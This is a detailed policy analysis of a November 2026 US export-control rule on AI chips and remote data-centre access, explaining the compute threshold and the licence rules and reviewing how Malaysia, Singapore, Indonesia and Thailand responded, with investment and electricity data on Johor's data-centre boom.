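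The control does not apply to Chinese customers' commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. This exemption could matter a great deal in Johor because ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops large language models. The same chips can do both kinds of work, and a company could switch them from recommendations to language models overnight. The control would then apply, though the hardware would look the same.

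BIS will review applications under the data-centre control case by case. Shipments of Blackwell chips to China still face a presumption of denial, so on paper a Chinese lab is more likely to get approval to rent Blackwells in Malaysia than to import them.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The "significant volume" is anything above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). BIS introduced TPP in October 2023 as a way to score chips of different designs on one scale. The formula for one chip is:

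TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers count them the same way in their advertised speeds, so TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. The formula includes bit length because shorter numbers are quicker to multiply. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same TPP at either length, and if the results differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers also often quote a doubled speed for tables of numbers that contain many zeros, but that doubled speed doesn't count towards TPP.

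An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP. A Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack performs about 2,500 trillion, which gives 40,000. Dividing 12,000,000 by these scores gives the number of chips at the threshold. The table's power figures are based on 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight H100s and 120 kilowatts for a Blackwell rack, and exclude cooling.

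| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Power they draw | Share of a 100-megawatt campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 | about 1 MW | about 1% |
| Blackwell (72-chip rack) | 40,000 | 300 | about 0.5 MW | about 0.5% |

Four Blackwell racks stay under the threshold, but five exceed it. A campus with 100 megawatts for its servers alone could run about 830 such racks, or 60,000 chips, with a combined 2.4 billion TPP, 200 times the threshold. A Chinese tenant could trigger the control while using just over 0.5% of a large Johor campus. As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach the threshold. Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra chips have a TPP of about 60,000 each, so 200 of them would reach it.

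The deals that drew attention to the region far exceed this threshold. The 2,304 Blackwells in the Jakarta deal come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold, and the 36,000 that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia come to 1.44 billion, or 120 times. The threshold is also low compared with the earlier Diffusion Rule's quota of 790 million TPP for a whole country.

The figure is also low compared with what training a large model requires. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 300 of them would need more than ten years to complete the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run. The rule's stated aim covers running advanced models as well as training them, which may be why the figure is so small, since 300 Blackwells could serve a finished model to a great many users.

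A lab might try to stay below the threshold by spreading its work over many buildings. The rule covers this case by adding up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten sites, each with 80 H100s for Chinese customers, would fall under the control if the operator ran them as a single cloud, because together they exceed 12 million TPP. Unlinked sites would stay under the threshold but would be much less useful to a lab for training one model.

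The rule is less clear about whether to count customers' computing power separately or together. Its preamble refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from the listed countries, and in another to computing power for "companies". Under the first wording, five unrelated Chinese tenants with 100 Blackwells each might all be under the limit, while under the second their combined total would exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve customers from the listed countries from the rest, and names the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for companies to raise in their comments to BIS.

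### Licences for five countries, and the American exemption

The rule has a separate licence requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, based on a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so a developer that moved its project elsewhere to avoid the requirement could still become subject to it.

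The exemption for American companies covers any company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is, but it requires regular reports. Stan says the exempt companies must file them monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, which will often be the server builder rather than the American cloud company that receives the machines.

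Whether a licence is needed depends on who receives or uses the chips, not who owns the building. A Singaporean landlord in Johor can lease a hall to Microsoft, and Microsoft can fill it with Blackwells without a licence. If the landlord buys the same racks and rents them out as its own cloud, its supplier must apply for a licence. The exemption lifts only the five-country requirement. An American company with a Chinese ultimate parent would appear to satisfy the exemption's wording, but the headquarters test would still prevent it from buying chips abroad without a licence.

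Three customers show how the controls fit together.

Suppose a Shanghai AI lab has a Singapore subsidiary with an office and staff. If the subsidiary wants to buy even one rack for Johor, the headquarters test requires a licence, as it has since 2023. If it instead rents 250 Blackwells from a Malaysian cloud operator with no other Chinese customers, the data-centre control does not apply, because the chips total 10 million TPP. The operator's supplier would still need a Malaysian licence for any new chips. If the subsidiary rents 1,000 Blackwells, the total is 40 million TPP, and a supplier that knows of the plan also needs a licence under the data-centre control. If the chips are already in Johor, the operator needs a licence under that control.

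Before 19 November 2026, a Malaysian bank that wanted 16 H100s in its own server room to detect fraudulent payments could buy them without a licence. Now its supplier needs one, even though no Chinese company is involved. The chips total about 253,000 TPP, roughly 2% of the 12-million threshold, but that threshold is part of the data-centre control and does not exempt the purchase. The bank can avoid the licence requirement by renting chips from a cloud operator, because neither control restricts what an operator may provide to a Malaysian customer.

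A US hyperscaler (a very large American cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) could bring 60,000 Blackwells to a 100-megawatt campus in Johor without a licence, as long as it filed the required reports. It could rent chips freely to the Malaysian bank, or to a Chinese online shop that used them only to rank products. But it would need a licence to give the Shanghai lab 1,000 Blackwells, because the data-centre control has no exemption for American operators.

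Operators in both tiers may therefore serve the same Chinese customers, but they get their chips in different ways. This difference puts the Malaysian operator at a disadvantage even if it has never had a Chinese tenant. When it competes with an American company for the bank's business, it must wait for a licence that the American company does not need and that BIS may refuse. The rule could therefore change who owns the servers in Johor without changing how many there are. Construction figures for 2027 might hold steady while Malaysian and Singaporean cloud companies lose ground to American ones.

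The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to overcome a legal presumption that an advanced chip is an AI chip meant for data centres. This affects chip designers in places that face a licence requirement, which now include Malaysia and Singapore. BIS wants to monitor companies that might have their own AI processors made in third countries, so the change closes off one alternative to buying from Nvidia.

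### When the rule took effect

Reports differ on when companies must comply. Johnson writes that those with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get the new licences. Under the text that BIS filed on 16 November, however, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster and Wiley Rein both read it that way. BIS did not invite comments before issuing the rule, and Johnson writes that it relied on the 2018 Act for the power to skip that step. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

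The 90 days, which end on 17 February 2027, apply only to data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold before publication. Sellers get only a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. A supplier that signed a contract in October to deliver racks to Johor, but had not shipped them by 19 November, needs a licence before shipping them.

Under the rule, an existing data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is milder than saying it will be breaking the law, perhaps because the control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers. If the chips arrived years ago and the tenant has not changed, none of these is taking place, so BIS may have little to prosecute. It can, however, refuse to let the operator have more chips. The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap by allowing BIS to license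 remote access itself.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Wiley Rein writes that before the new rule, US export controls "did not bar" data centres from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the hardware would need a licence. The rule's drafters disagree in their assertions about earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

The preamble presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", since the EAR already required a licence for chips destined "for" companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The meaning of "for" may matter a great deal in the Jakarta case. Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the user before Indosat bought the racks, so an official could argue that Indosat was buying *for* INF Tech and that the headquarters test applied from the start. Against that, Indosat owned the machines, kept them in its own building and sold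 only their use, which BIS had told companies in 2009 and 2014 was outside the regulations. Crowell & Moring's summary of the May 2026 guidance also puts "bona fide data center operators" in a separate category, which suggests that BIS did not then regard every rental to a Chinese customer as a sale to that customer.

Judging by the texts, the operators have the stronger argument where they offered ordinary cloud services to many customers. Their argument is weaker where someone bought a whole cluster specifically for one Chinese company, especially if that company chose the equipment or guaranteed payment for it. The 90-day period fits this reading, because BIS is unlikely to have invited existing services to apply for permission to continue if it thought all of them had been illegal from the start. However, the invitation does not protect any operator from prosecution over an earlier shipment.

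The EAR forbid anyone, not only a data centre's operator, to finance, store, service or otherwise deal in goods knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with them. If a cluster reached Johor unlawfully in 2025, the landlord, the maintenance company and the bank that lent against the servers could all be exposed to liability once they knew of it.

### The threat to governments

Most export controls burden companies, but the November 2026 rule also contains a warning to states. The Commerce Department will monitor "for countries that tolerate evasion" and may consider consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing for the country in the US export-control system. It may also temporarily ban exports to foreign companies and individuals involved in the evasion, or place them on the Entity List, the BIS list of parties that can receive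 controlled US goods only under licence.

Import restrictions are the most striking item, because they would fall on industries that have nothing to do with computing. If a country's customs officers missed a rack of servers, its exports of furniture and rubber gloves to the United States could be restricted. The rule's summary does not define "tolerate", so it is unclear whether a government must know of the evasion or whether an underfunded inspectorate is enough. Until this is clarified, a government that merely administers badly runs the same risk as one that hedges.

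The warning also affects how to interpret these governments' earlier conduct. In 2025, Malaysian officials, Nvidia and most trade lawyers would not have thought that Chinese tenants who only rented were evading any American rule. If a Malaysian ministry took no interest in those tenants then, that is poor evidence of a deliberate policy to let restricted computing power through. It would be much better evidence if, after 17 February 2027, the ministry took no interest in an operator running five racks of Blackwells for a Chinese lab without a licence.

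## The official record: what Southeast Asian governments have agreed, enacted and refused

Malaysian ministers had been dealing with Washington over AI chips for more than a year and a half when it threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" in its November 2026 rule. Nearly everything they did in that time concerned chips that might leave Malaysia, and they left operators to decide who could use the chips that stayed. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia required no licence to import AI chips and did not make data centres disclose their end users. Nvidia went further, requiring its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offered. The company may therefore have known more than Malaysian officials about who was renting chips in Johor.

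### The promise to track shipments, March 2025

In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into Malaysia. As Fortune reported, he said Washington wanted to be sure that servers reached their intended destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship". He had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules for data centres.

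To follow every shipment, a government needs to know when chips arrive and where they go next. An import permit would be the obvious way to find out, but twenty months later Malaysia still had none. Weak administration could explain why so little followed the announcement. So could a wish to satisfy Washington without giving investors more paperwork, which is closer to hedging. It is unclear from the public record which explanation is right, because nobody has published what the task force recommended or why ministers stopped short of an import permit.

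### The Huawei announcement, May 2025

On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced a national AI system that would run on Ascend processors from China's Huawei. Skyvast, a Malaysian firm, was to install 3,000 of them by 2026. Less than a week earlier, BIS had warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaching US export controls. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, cited Teo's announcement as a sign that Chinese AI technology was already spreading abroad.

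The next day, Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei and gave no reason. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) then described the project as a private venture that the government had neither developed nor endorsed. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

This is the nearest Malaysia has come to preparing a fallback in case it lost American chips. One ministry promoted a private company's plan, and another disowned it almost at once. The quick disavowal suggests American pressure, and the announcement suggests poor coordination, since a deliberate hedge would presumably have had the trade ministry's agreement first. The evidence of hedging would have been strong if the state had paid for a few thousand Ascends and kept them running despite American complaints. The episode could still count as hedging under Goh's definition, which allows for hedging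 by accident, but not under Haacke's, which requires a strategy by national leaders.

### The export permit, July 2025

Malaysia introduced its first legal measure on chips on 14 July 2025, when MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or moving such chips through Malaysia now needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010.

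The Act normally applies to a list of controlled goods, which did not include AI chips. MITI therefore relied on section 12, a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods. It requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the item or use it for a "restricted activity".

MITI announced that *all* exports of these chips needed a permit, but section 12, the legal basis for the announcement, depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. Suppose a company in Johor sells a hundred used H100s to a university in Vietnam and has no reason to doubt the buyer. The announcement would require a permit, but section 12 arguably would not. The Act also defines restricted activities in terms of weapons of mass destruction, and training a commercial chatbot is hard to classify as one of those activities.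 MITI said the permit was a way to close regulatory gaps while it reviewed whether to add the chips to the list. Listing them would remove the difficulty, because a listed item needs a permit whatever the exporter suspects.

MITI promised "strict legal action" against violators but named no fine or prison term. It has since warned that giving customs officers false information about such goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). This second offence may be easier to prove, because a prosecutor needs to show that the paperwork was false but not what anyone meant to do with the chips.

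Malaysia's permit requirement addresses diversion and applies only when a chip leaves the country. No permit would be needed if a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary imported a thousand GPUs, or if a local operator imported them and rented them to a lab in Shanghai. US law already required a licence for the subsidiary's purchase.

The permit fits the prediction that a hedging government will enforce American controls only partly, but a purely commercial government would have set the same limits. The timing also suggests pressure, since news of the Commerce Department's draft licence requirements broke that same month. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) attributes the Malaysian controls to pressure from Washington. The permit covers only chips "of US origin", so Malaysia had written one great power's concern into its own trade controls, which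 fits poorly with a policy of treating both powers alike.

### The trade agreement, October 2025

On 26 October 2025 President Donald Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur that went much further. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also make sure that its companies do not "backfill" the controls by supplying what American companies may not.

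The article's next paragraph is softer, requiring Malaysia only to cooperate "with a view to" restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List, so far as its own law allows. Malaysia also agrees to explore a system for screening foreign investment. In return, the United States may take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its export controls, but does not commit to doing so. The November 2026 rule gave Malaysia no visible credit for having signed.

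MITI described these clauses to Malaysians in much milder terms. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and any measures remain subject to Malaysian law. The ministry left out the promise to align with unilateral controls. It was right that the promise works through Malaysia's "domestic regulatory process", which gives the government some say over how and when to act, but this discretion does not remove the obligation to align. The US summary was also mild. *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative, mentions only "cooperating on export controls".

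MITI also said that Article 5.1, on matching American trade restrictions against other countries, preserved Malaysia's neutrality because it applied only to shared concerns and left time for discussion. The text does refer to a shared concern, but it lets the United States decide whether its own restriction is relevant to its security. Malaysia "shall" then adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree a timetable for one. Malaysia could delay and bargain, but it would struggle to refuse outright without breaking the agreement.

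Malaysia fairly clearly signed the agreement to avoid higher US tariffs. MITI warned that without a deal, the country's exports to the US, worth RM198.65 billion in 2024, would face a tariff of 24% or higher instead of 19%, with no exemptions. The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025) reports that the ministry called the agreement a measured response to unilateral American tariffs, not a conventional free trade agreement that Malaysia had sought.

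Malaysia therefore promised alignment to get a lower tariff, whereas a hedging government might have accepted the higher one. Two days later, also in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN and China signed an upgrade of their free trade agreement, but this is poor evidence that Malaysia was offsetting the American deal with a gesture to Beijing. Negotiators had finished the upgrade's text in May, ten other countries were party to it, and it would have been signed regardless. Compliance under pressure is a better explanation than hedging for Malaysia's decision to sign the American deal.

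### Is the agreement in force?

On 20 February 2026, less than four months after the agreement, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers statute behind Trump's tariff threat did not let a president impose broad tariffs. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* argues that the ruling removed the legal instrument on which the whole agreement rested.

Johari Abdul Ghani, who had succeeded Zafrul as trade minister, went further. In March he said of the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), "It is not on hold. It is no longer there," according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). By June, The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described the pact as unratified, which is not the same as void. In late November Johari was relying on it again. Free Malaysia Today's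 *Kadar tarif* (2026) reports that he wants to keep total tariffs on Malaysian goods within the 19% agreed under the ART, that Washington has mentioned a range of 18% to 25%, and that talks will run into the first quarter of 2027.

"Unratified" is the most accurate of these descriptions. The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments notify each other that their legal procedures are complete, or on another date they agree. To leave, a party must give 180 days' written notice. An American court's ruling on the president's tariff powers neither brings the agreement into force nor ends it. The export-control clause therefore does not appear to bind Malaysia at present, but the text still exists and the two sides could revive it.

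Domestic politics accounts for some of the confusion. MITI's FAQ opens with four questions about sovereignty, so the ministry evidently expected criticism on that subject. Because the deal was Zafrul's, Johari could disown an unpopular concession at home while keeping the part that helped exporters. He also had reason to stay on good terms with Washington, which in March had opened an investigation of Malaysia and other economies under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows new tariffs in response to unfair trade practices, and the Supreme Court's ruling did not affect it.

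### Malaysia in November 2026

In two weeks, the Malaysian government changed its position several times on Speedmatrix, a company that rented space in Malaysian data centres. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The case drew international attention on 8 November, when the press reported a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive.

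| Date | Speaker | Position on Speedmatrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Johari | Not under investigation, for lack of credible evidence or a formal foreign request |
| 12 November | Johari | No plans to investigate, and no law that seemed to apply if the chips were for its own use |
| 13 November | MITI | Never cleared; officials were checking with customs whether any chips had left |
| 13 November | Anwar | No indication that chips had left, and no formal request, but Malaysia would cooperate |
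| 24 November | MITI | Data-centre operators should not host or serve it |

Johari heads MITI, so the disagreement on 12 and 13 November was between a minister and his own officials. By 18 November, AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Malaysia was investigating the company. Johari said the same day he had received no evidence of data-centre tenants trading or re-exporting chips in violation of American rules. He said "We cannot simply accuse" and wanted the exporters' names and shipping manifests first.

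His earlier remark that no law applied was a reasonable reading of Malaysian law, though it sounds evasive. Speedmatrix had needed no permit to import its servers, and the July 2025 permit requirement applied only if they left the country. If the chips were still in Johor and a Chinese customer was using them, that broke no Malaysian rule. MITI explained on 13 November that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account. A year earlier, the Malaysian government had signed a promise to align with such controls.

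The United States announced the new rule on 16 November. Two days later Johari called on data-centre operators to comply, describing the chips as strategic assets. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his officials were asking the American embassy and trade representatives about licences and services to third parties. He planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects, some of them still under construction, once Washington had officially explained the requirements. His call was consistent with MITI's position, because a government can advise companies to obey a foreign law while leaving Washington to enforce it.

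Johari had also announced on 12 November that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres. People planning to build one would have to disclose who would operate it, where it would be and how many GPUs they would bring in. This would partly deliver the monitoring that Zafrul had promised in March 2025, because inspectors could compare the chips at a site with the number declared and notice if any were missing. But the proposal as Johari described it does not mention customers, so a data centre could comply while using all its chips to serve a lab in Hangzhou. Johari wanted imported chips to be for "domestic use" and not for re-export, and he did not explain whether a chip in Johor with a user in China is in domestic use. Whether the policy would restrict remote access depends largely on that definition.

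The firmest step was the notice of 24 November, which came just after the US put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) was to advise every operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. MITI also corrected the US list, which had placed an Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed in Malaysia.

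This was advice, and MITI announced no new offence for ignoring it. But it went beyond the listing in one respect, because leasing floor space to a company is not in itself a supply of controlled goods. Malaysia was also doing roughly what Article 5.2 of the unratified agreement describes, though it was not bound to.

Malaysia did not act on its own initiative, so going further than the listing required does not necessarily mean that it had joined the American side. Its notice came soon after the listing and eight days after the US threatened import restrictions. Malaysia also had a commercial reason to act. By Mustaffa's account of MIDA's figures, American companies were the largest source of approved foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion against roughly RM38 billion from China. A government with no interest in balance would also have dropped seven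 companies to protect that relationship, so the decision does not show that Malaysia is hedging. Evidence of hedging would have to come later, for example if Malaysia kept a large and lawful Chinese tenant that Washington wanted out.

### Singapore

Singapore's position has been much steadier. It enforces multilateral export controls, and its ministers have told parliament that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. They still expect companies in Singapore to respect those unilateral controls, and they object to anyone using the country's name to get around them.

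Singapore prosecutes the deception that smuggling usually involves. Suppliers typically ask resellers who will use the servers they buy. A reseller that lies may have committed fraud against the supplier, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years under Singapore's penal code. A false customs declaration is also an offence. Prosecutors do not have to prove a breach of American law. In early 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end users.

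This method works only if someone has lied. A Singapore cloud company that told its supplier it would rent the machines to a Chinese lab, and then did so, would not have deceived anyone. Singapore could therefore prosecute some diversion without adopting the American policy behind the controls or restricting openly disclosed rentals to Chinese companies.

Singapore has nevertheless moved closer to the United States on technology supply chains. In December 2025 it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a group led by the State Department to secure the supply of AI inputs from minerals to chips. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Britain also signed. The declaration sets out shared aims and is not a treaty. Eleven months later, Singapore was on the list of places with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", so any protection from membership did not extend to chip licences.

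Two Singapore ministries, one for digital development and the other for energy, trade and industry, responded to the new rule within hours on 16 November. In a joint statement quoted in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), they said they were studying the measure, consulting affected companies and talking to American officials about its scope. They were also exploring "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", which presumably means easier licences or an exemption.

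In carefully worded statements, Singapore's ministries say they do not "condone" companies that use Singapore to violate the laws of other countries, but will "act against those who flout our laws". Singapore held this position in early 2025 and restated it on the day the United States put the country under a licence requirement.

Days earlier, on 12 November, Singapore's authorities had complained publicly that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation covering Megaspeed and other companies. The home affairs ministry was especially critical over Super Micro, an American server builder with an office in Singapore that is part of the same inquiry. Singapore would probably not have started this dispute that week if it were merely complying.

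Singapore's consistency, impartial enforcement and refusal to adopt one power's controls as its own fit Kuik's account of hedging. They also fit the interests of a trading hub that depends on its reputation for predictable law, and Singapore has not yet had to choose between hedging and those interests. After losing unrestricted access to American chips, it asked for trusted access. That request and Pax Silica lend some support to Haacke's view that Singapore has gone beyond hedging and leans towards the United States, though he was writing about submarines and patrol aircraft.

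### Indonesia and Thailand

Indonesia has taken few steps of its own on chips. In July 2025, a joint statement with Washington on tariffs included a commitment to cooperate on export controls, six months after Indonesia became a full member of BRICS, the group that includes China and Russia. Neither step was about data centres, though together they look like textbook diversification. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that after the November rule, the Indonesian government said it was reviewing the measure and asking industry how it might affect operations and investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local office as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. Waiting for the request is consistent with hedging, but equally with a government that lacks the staff or interest to look for smuggled chips itself.

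Thailand is a US treaty ally, so its cooperation is weaker evidence of US pressure than Malaysia's would be. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was "prepared" for the rule, did not want Thailand to become a transshipment hub for goods bound for China, and would look more closely at companies, "especially data centers". Thailand also had a tariff at stake. On 17 November, the day after the US announced the rule, Trump and the Thai prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, met in Manila and issued the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement* (2026), which declared their trade negotiations substantially concluded. Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026) notes that the statement gave no tariff rates or effective date, and that Thailand, like Malaysia, remains under a Section 301 investigation. With the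 rate still unsettled, Thai ministers had good reason to promise scrutiny. Tariff pressure will be a less convincing explanation for their cooperation if they still send inspectors into data centres after an agreement is signed.

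## Investment and capacity data: why data centres were built in Johor

On 4 November 2026, twelve days before the United States announced its licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Johari told reporters that the country's 117 approved data centres would together need about 23,500 megawatts at full load. That is more than the 22,500 megawatts the energy ministry expects all of Malaysia to need in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). Only 55 of the 117 centres were operating in November. Teoh cites unnamed people in the industry who put working capacity at roughly 1,400 megawatts, or 6% of what all 117 would need. The rest is under construction or planned, and developers will probably never build some of it.

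### What the figures measure

Ministers most often quote approved investment, the sum companies propose to spend on projects the government has accepted. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion of it in the first nine months of 2026, across 86 projects. That was 35% of all approved investment in Malaysia. In 2021, data centres made up RM1.25 billion, or 0.4%.

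A company whose investment is approved may take years to spend the money, or never spend it. Foreign approvals across the whole economy were RM212.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's approved investments rise 20.7 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). Actual foreign direct investment in 2025 was RM66 billion, according to Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026). The periods differ, and direct investment excludes what a company borrows locally, but those differences do not easily explain so wide a gap.

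Official counts of projects contradict one another. In late October 2026 the government counted 117 approved data centres worth RM385.7 billion, according to The Star's *Govt to ensure power demands of data centres do not affect other industries* (2026). Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion* reports that MITI counted 60 projects worth RM368.39 billion approved in Peninsular Malaysia alone since the Data Centre Task Force began work in 2025. Subtracting MITI's figures leaves about RM17 billion for the other 57 centres, but the government had approved six projects worth RM68.9 billion between 2021 and mid-2024, before the task force began work, according to TechNode Global. Two weeks before MITI's cut-off date, the Digital Ministry credited the same task force with only 27 approvals worth RM225.97 billion, according to The Star's *27 data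 centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026).

The ministries may be counting different things, such as applications, building phases or whole campuses. Figures from two dates can be safely compared only if they come from the same series. MITI's series has the advantage of showing each project's stage. Of its 60 projects, four were operating on 1 November 2026, 13 were under construction and 43 were still being planned.

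Electricity figures are more informative, but they vary enormously depending on whether they cover projects' potential or actual use. The approved supply and the 2030 forecast below come from The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026), and the April figures come from EdgeProp's *Malaysia’s data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity* (2026).

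| Measure for Malaysia | Megawatts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum demand of all 117 approved centres | 23,500 | November 2026 |
| Electricity supply approved for data centre projects | 12,300 | August 2026 |
| Official forecast of maximum demand in 2030 | 8,390 | October 2026 |
| Approved maximum demand, compared with actual use | 2,050 | April 2026 |
| Capacity in operation, industry estimate | 1,400 | November 2026 |
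| Electricity actually used | 1,102 | April 2026 |

Developers have good reasons to reserve more power than they need. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa anonymously that operators sign for large amounts to lock in the price. If the demand arrives, the profit can outweigh the penalty for unused power. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reports that Malaysia's Energy Commission also found signs of speculative applications when it checked projects' customer commitments and actual consumption. The government worries about stranded assets, meaning power stations and substations that the country builds for customers who never come.

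Electricity consumption is the best evidence that the boom is real, because an empty data hall draws very little power. Bernama's *The Rise of Data Centres* reports that data centres drew about 100 megawatts from the grid in early 2024 and 485 megawatts in March 2025. By April 2026 they were drawing 1,102 megawatts, about eleven times the early 2024 level. The effect also appears in Malaysia's national accounts. AsiaOne's *Data centre boom powers Malaysia's Q3 GDP to 5.5% expansion, DOSM says* (2026) describes data centres as a core engine of growth in construction, digital services and electronics manufacturing in the third quarter of 2026. Neither measure shows whose servers are running or whether they contain AI chips.

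Most of this capacity is in Johor. The state's chief minister said in August 2025 that it had 78.6% of the country's operational capacity, according to The Star.

### Singapore's pause and the timing of the boom

Singapore stopped allowing new data centres in 2019, three years before the first American chip controls, so the controls cannot have started the move to Johor. The early move was small. In 2021, two years into the pause, data centres were a tiny part of Malaysia's approvals, and DC Byte put Johor's capacity at 10 megawatts. Chandler cites a count of about a dozen data centres operating or under construction in Johor in 2022, and more than 40 by April 2025. Data centre investment in Malaysia passed $10 billion in 2023 and tripled in 2024. By then Singapore had lifted the pause, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the United States had imposed its controls.

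Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), credits the pause with bringing Johor $35 billion. That seems too much to attribute to the pause alone, because all the projects Johor had approved by mid-2025, more than three years after the pause ended, were worth only about $39 billion (RM164.45 billion).

The estimate is more plausible if it includes Singapore's later rationing. In 2024 Singapore offered 300 megawatts, a fifth of the 1,500 megawatts that JLL, a property consultancy, found under construction in Johor (NewPages, *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*, 2026). A company that wanted a 100-megawatt campus would have needed a third of Singapore's allotment. Singapore's draft Digital Infrastructure Bill would also raise standards by setting energy-efficiency requirements, and operators have asked for enough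 time to meet them (Lee, *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets*, 2026).

Malaysia made it easy to build across the border in Johor. In 2023 Tenaga Nasional, the main electricity company, introduced a fast track called the Green Lane Pathway, which aims to cut the wait for a data centre's grid connection from more than three years to 12 months or less. AI servers lose value as each new generation of chips arrives, so saving two years may matter more to their owners than cheap land.

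Tax breaks helped too. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by AMRO, which monitors the economies of ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea, describes tax allowances of 60% or 100% of capital spending, or a special tax rate of 10% or 15%. Existing companies can get allowances of 30% or 60%. At Malaysia's ordinary company tax rate of 24%, a 100% allowance on RM1 billion of spending could save a company RM240 million in tax, if it made enough profit to use the full allowance.

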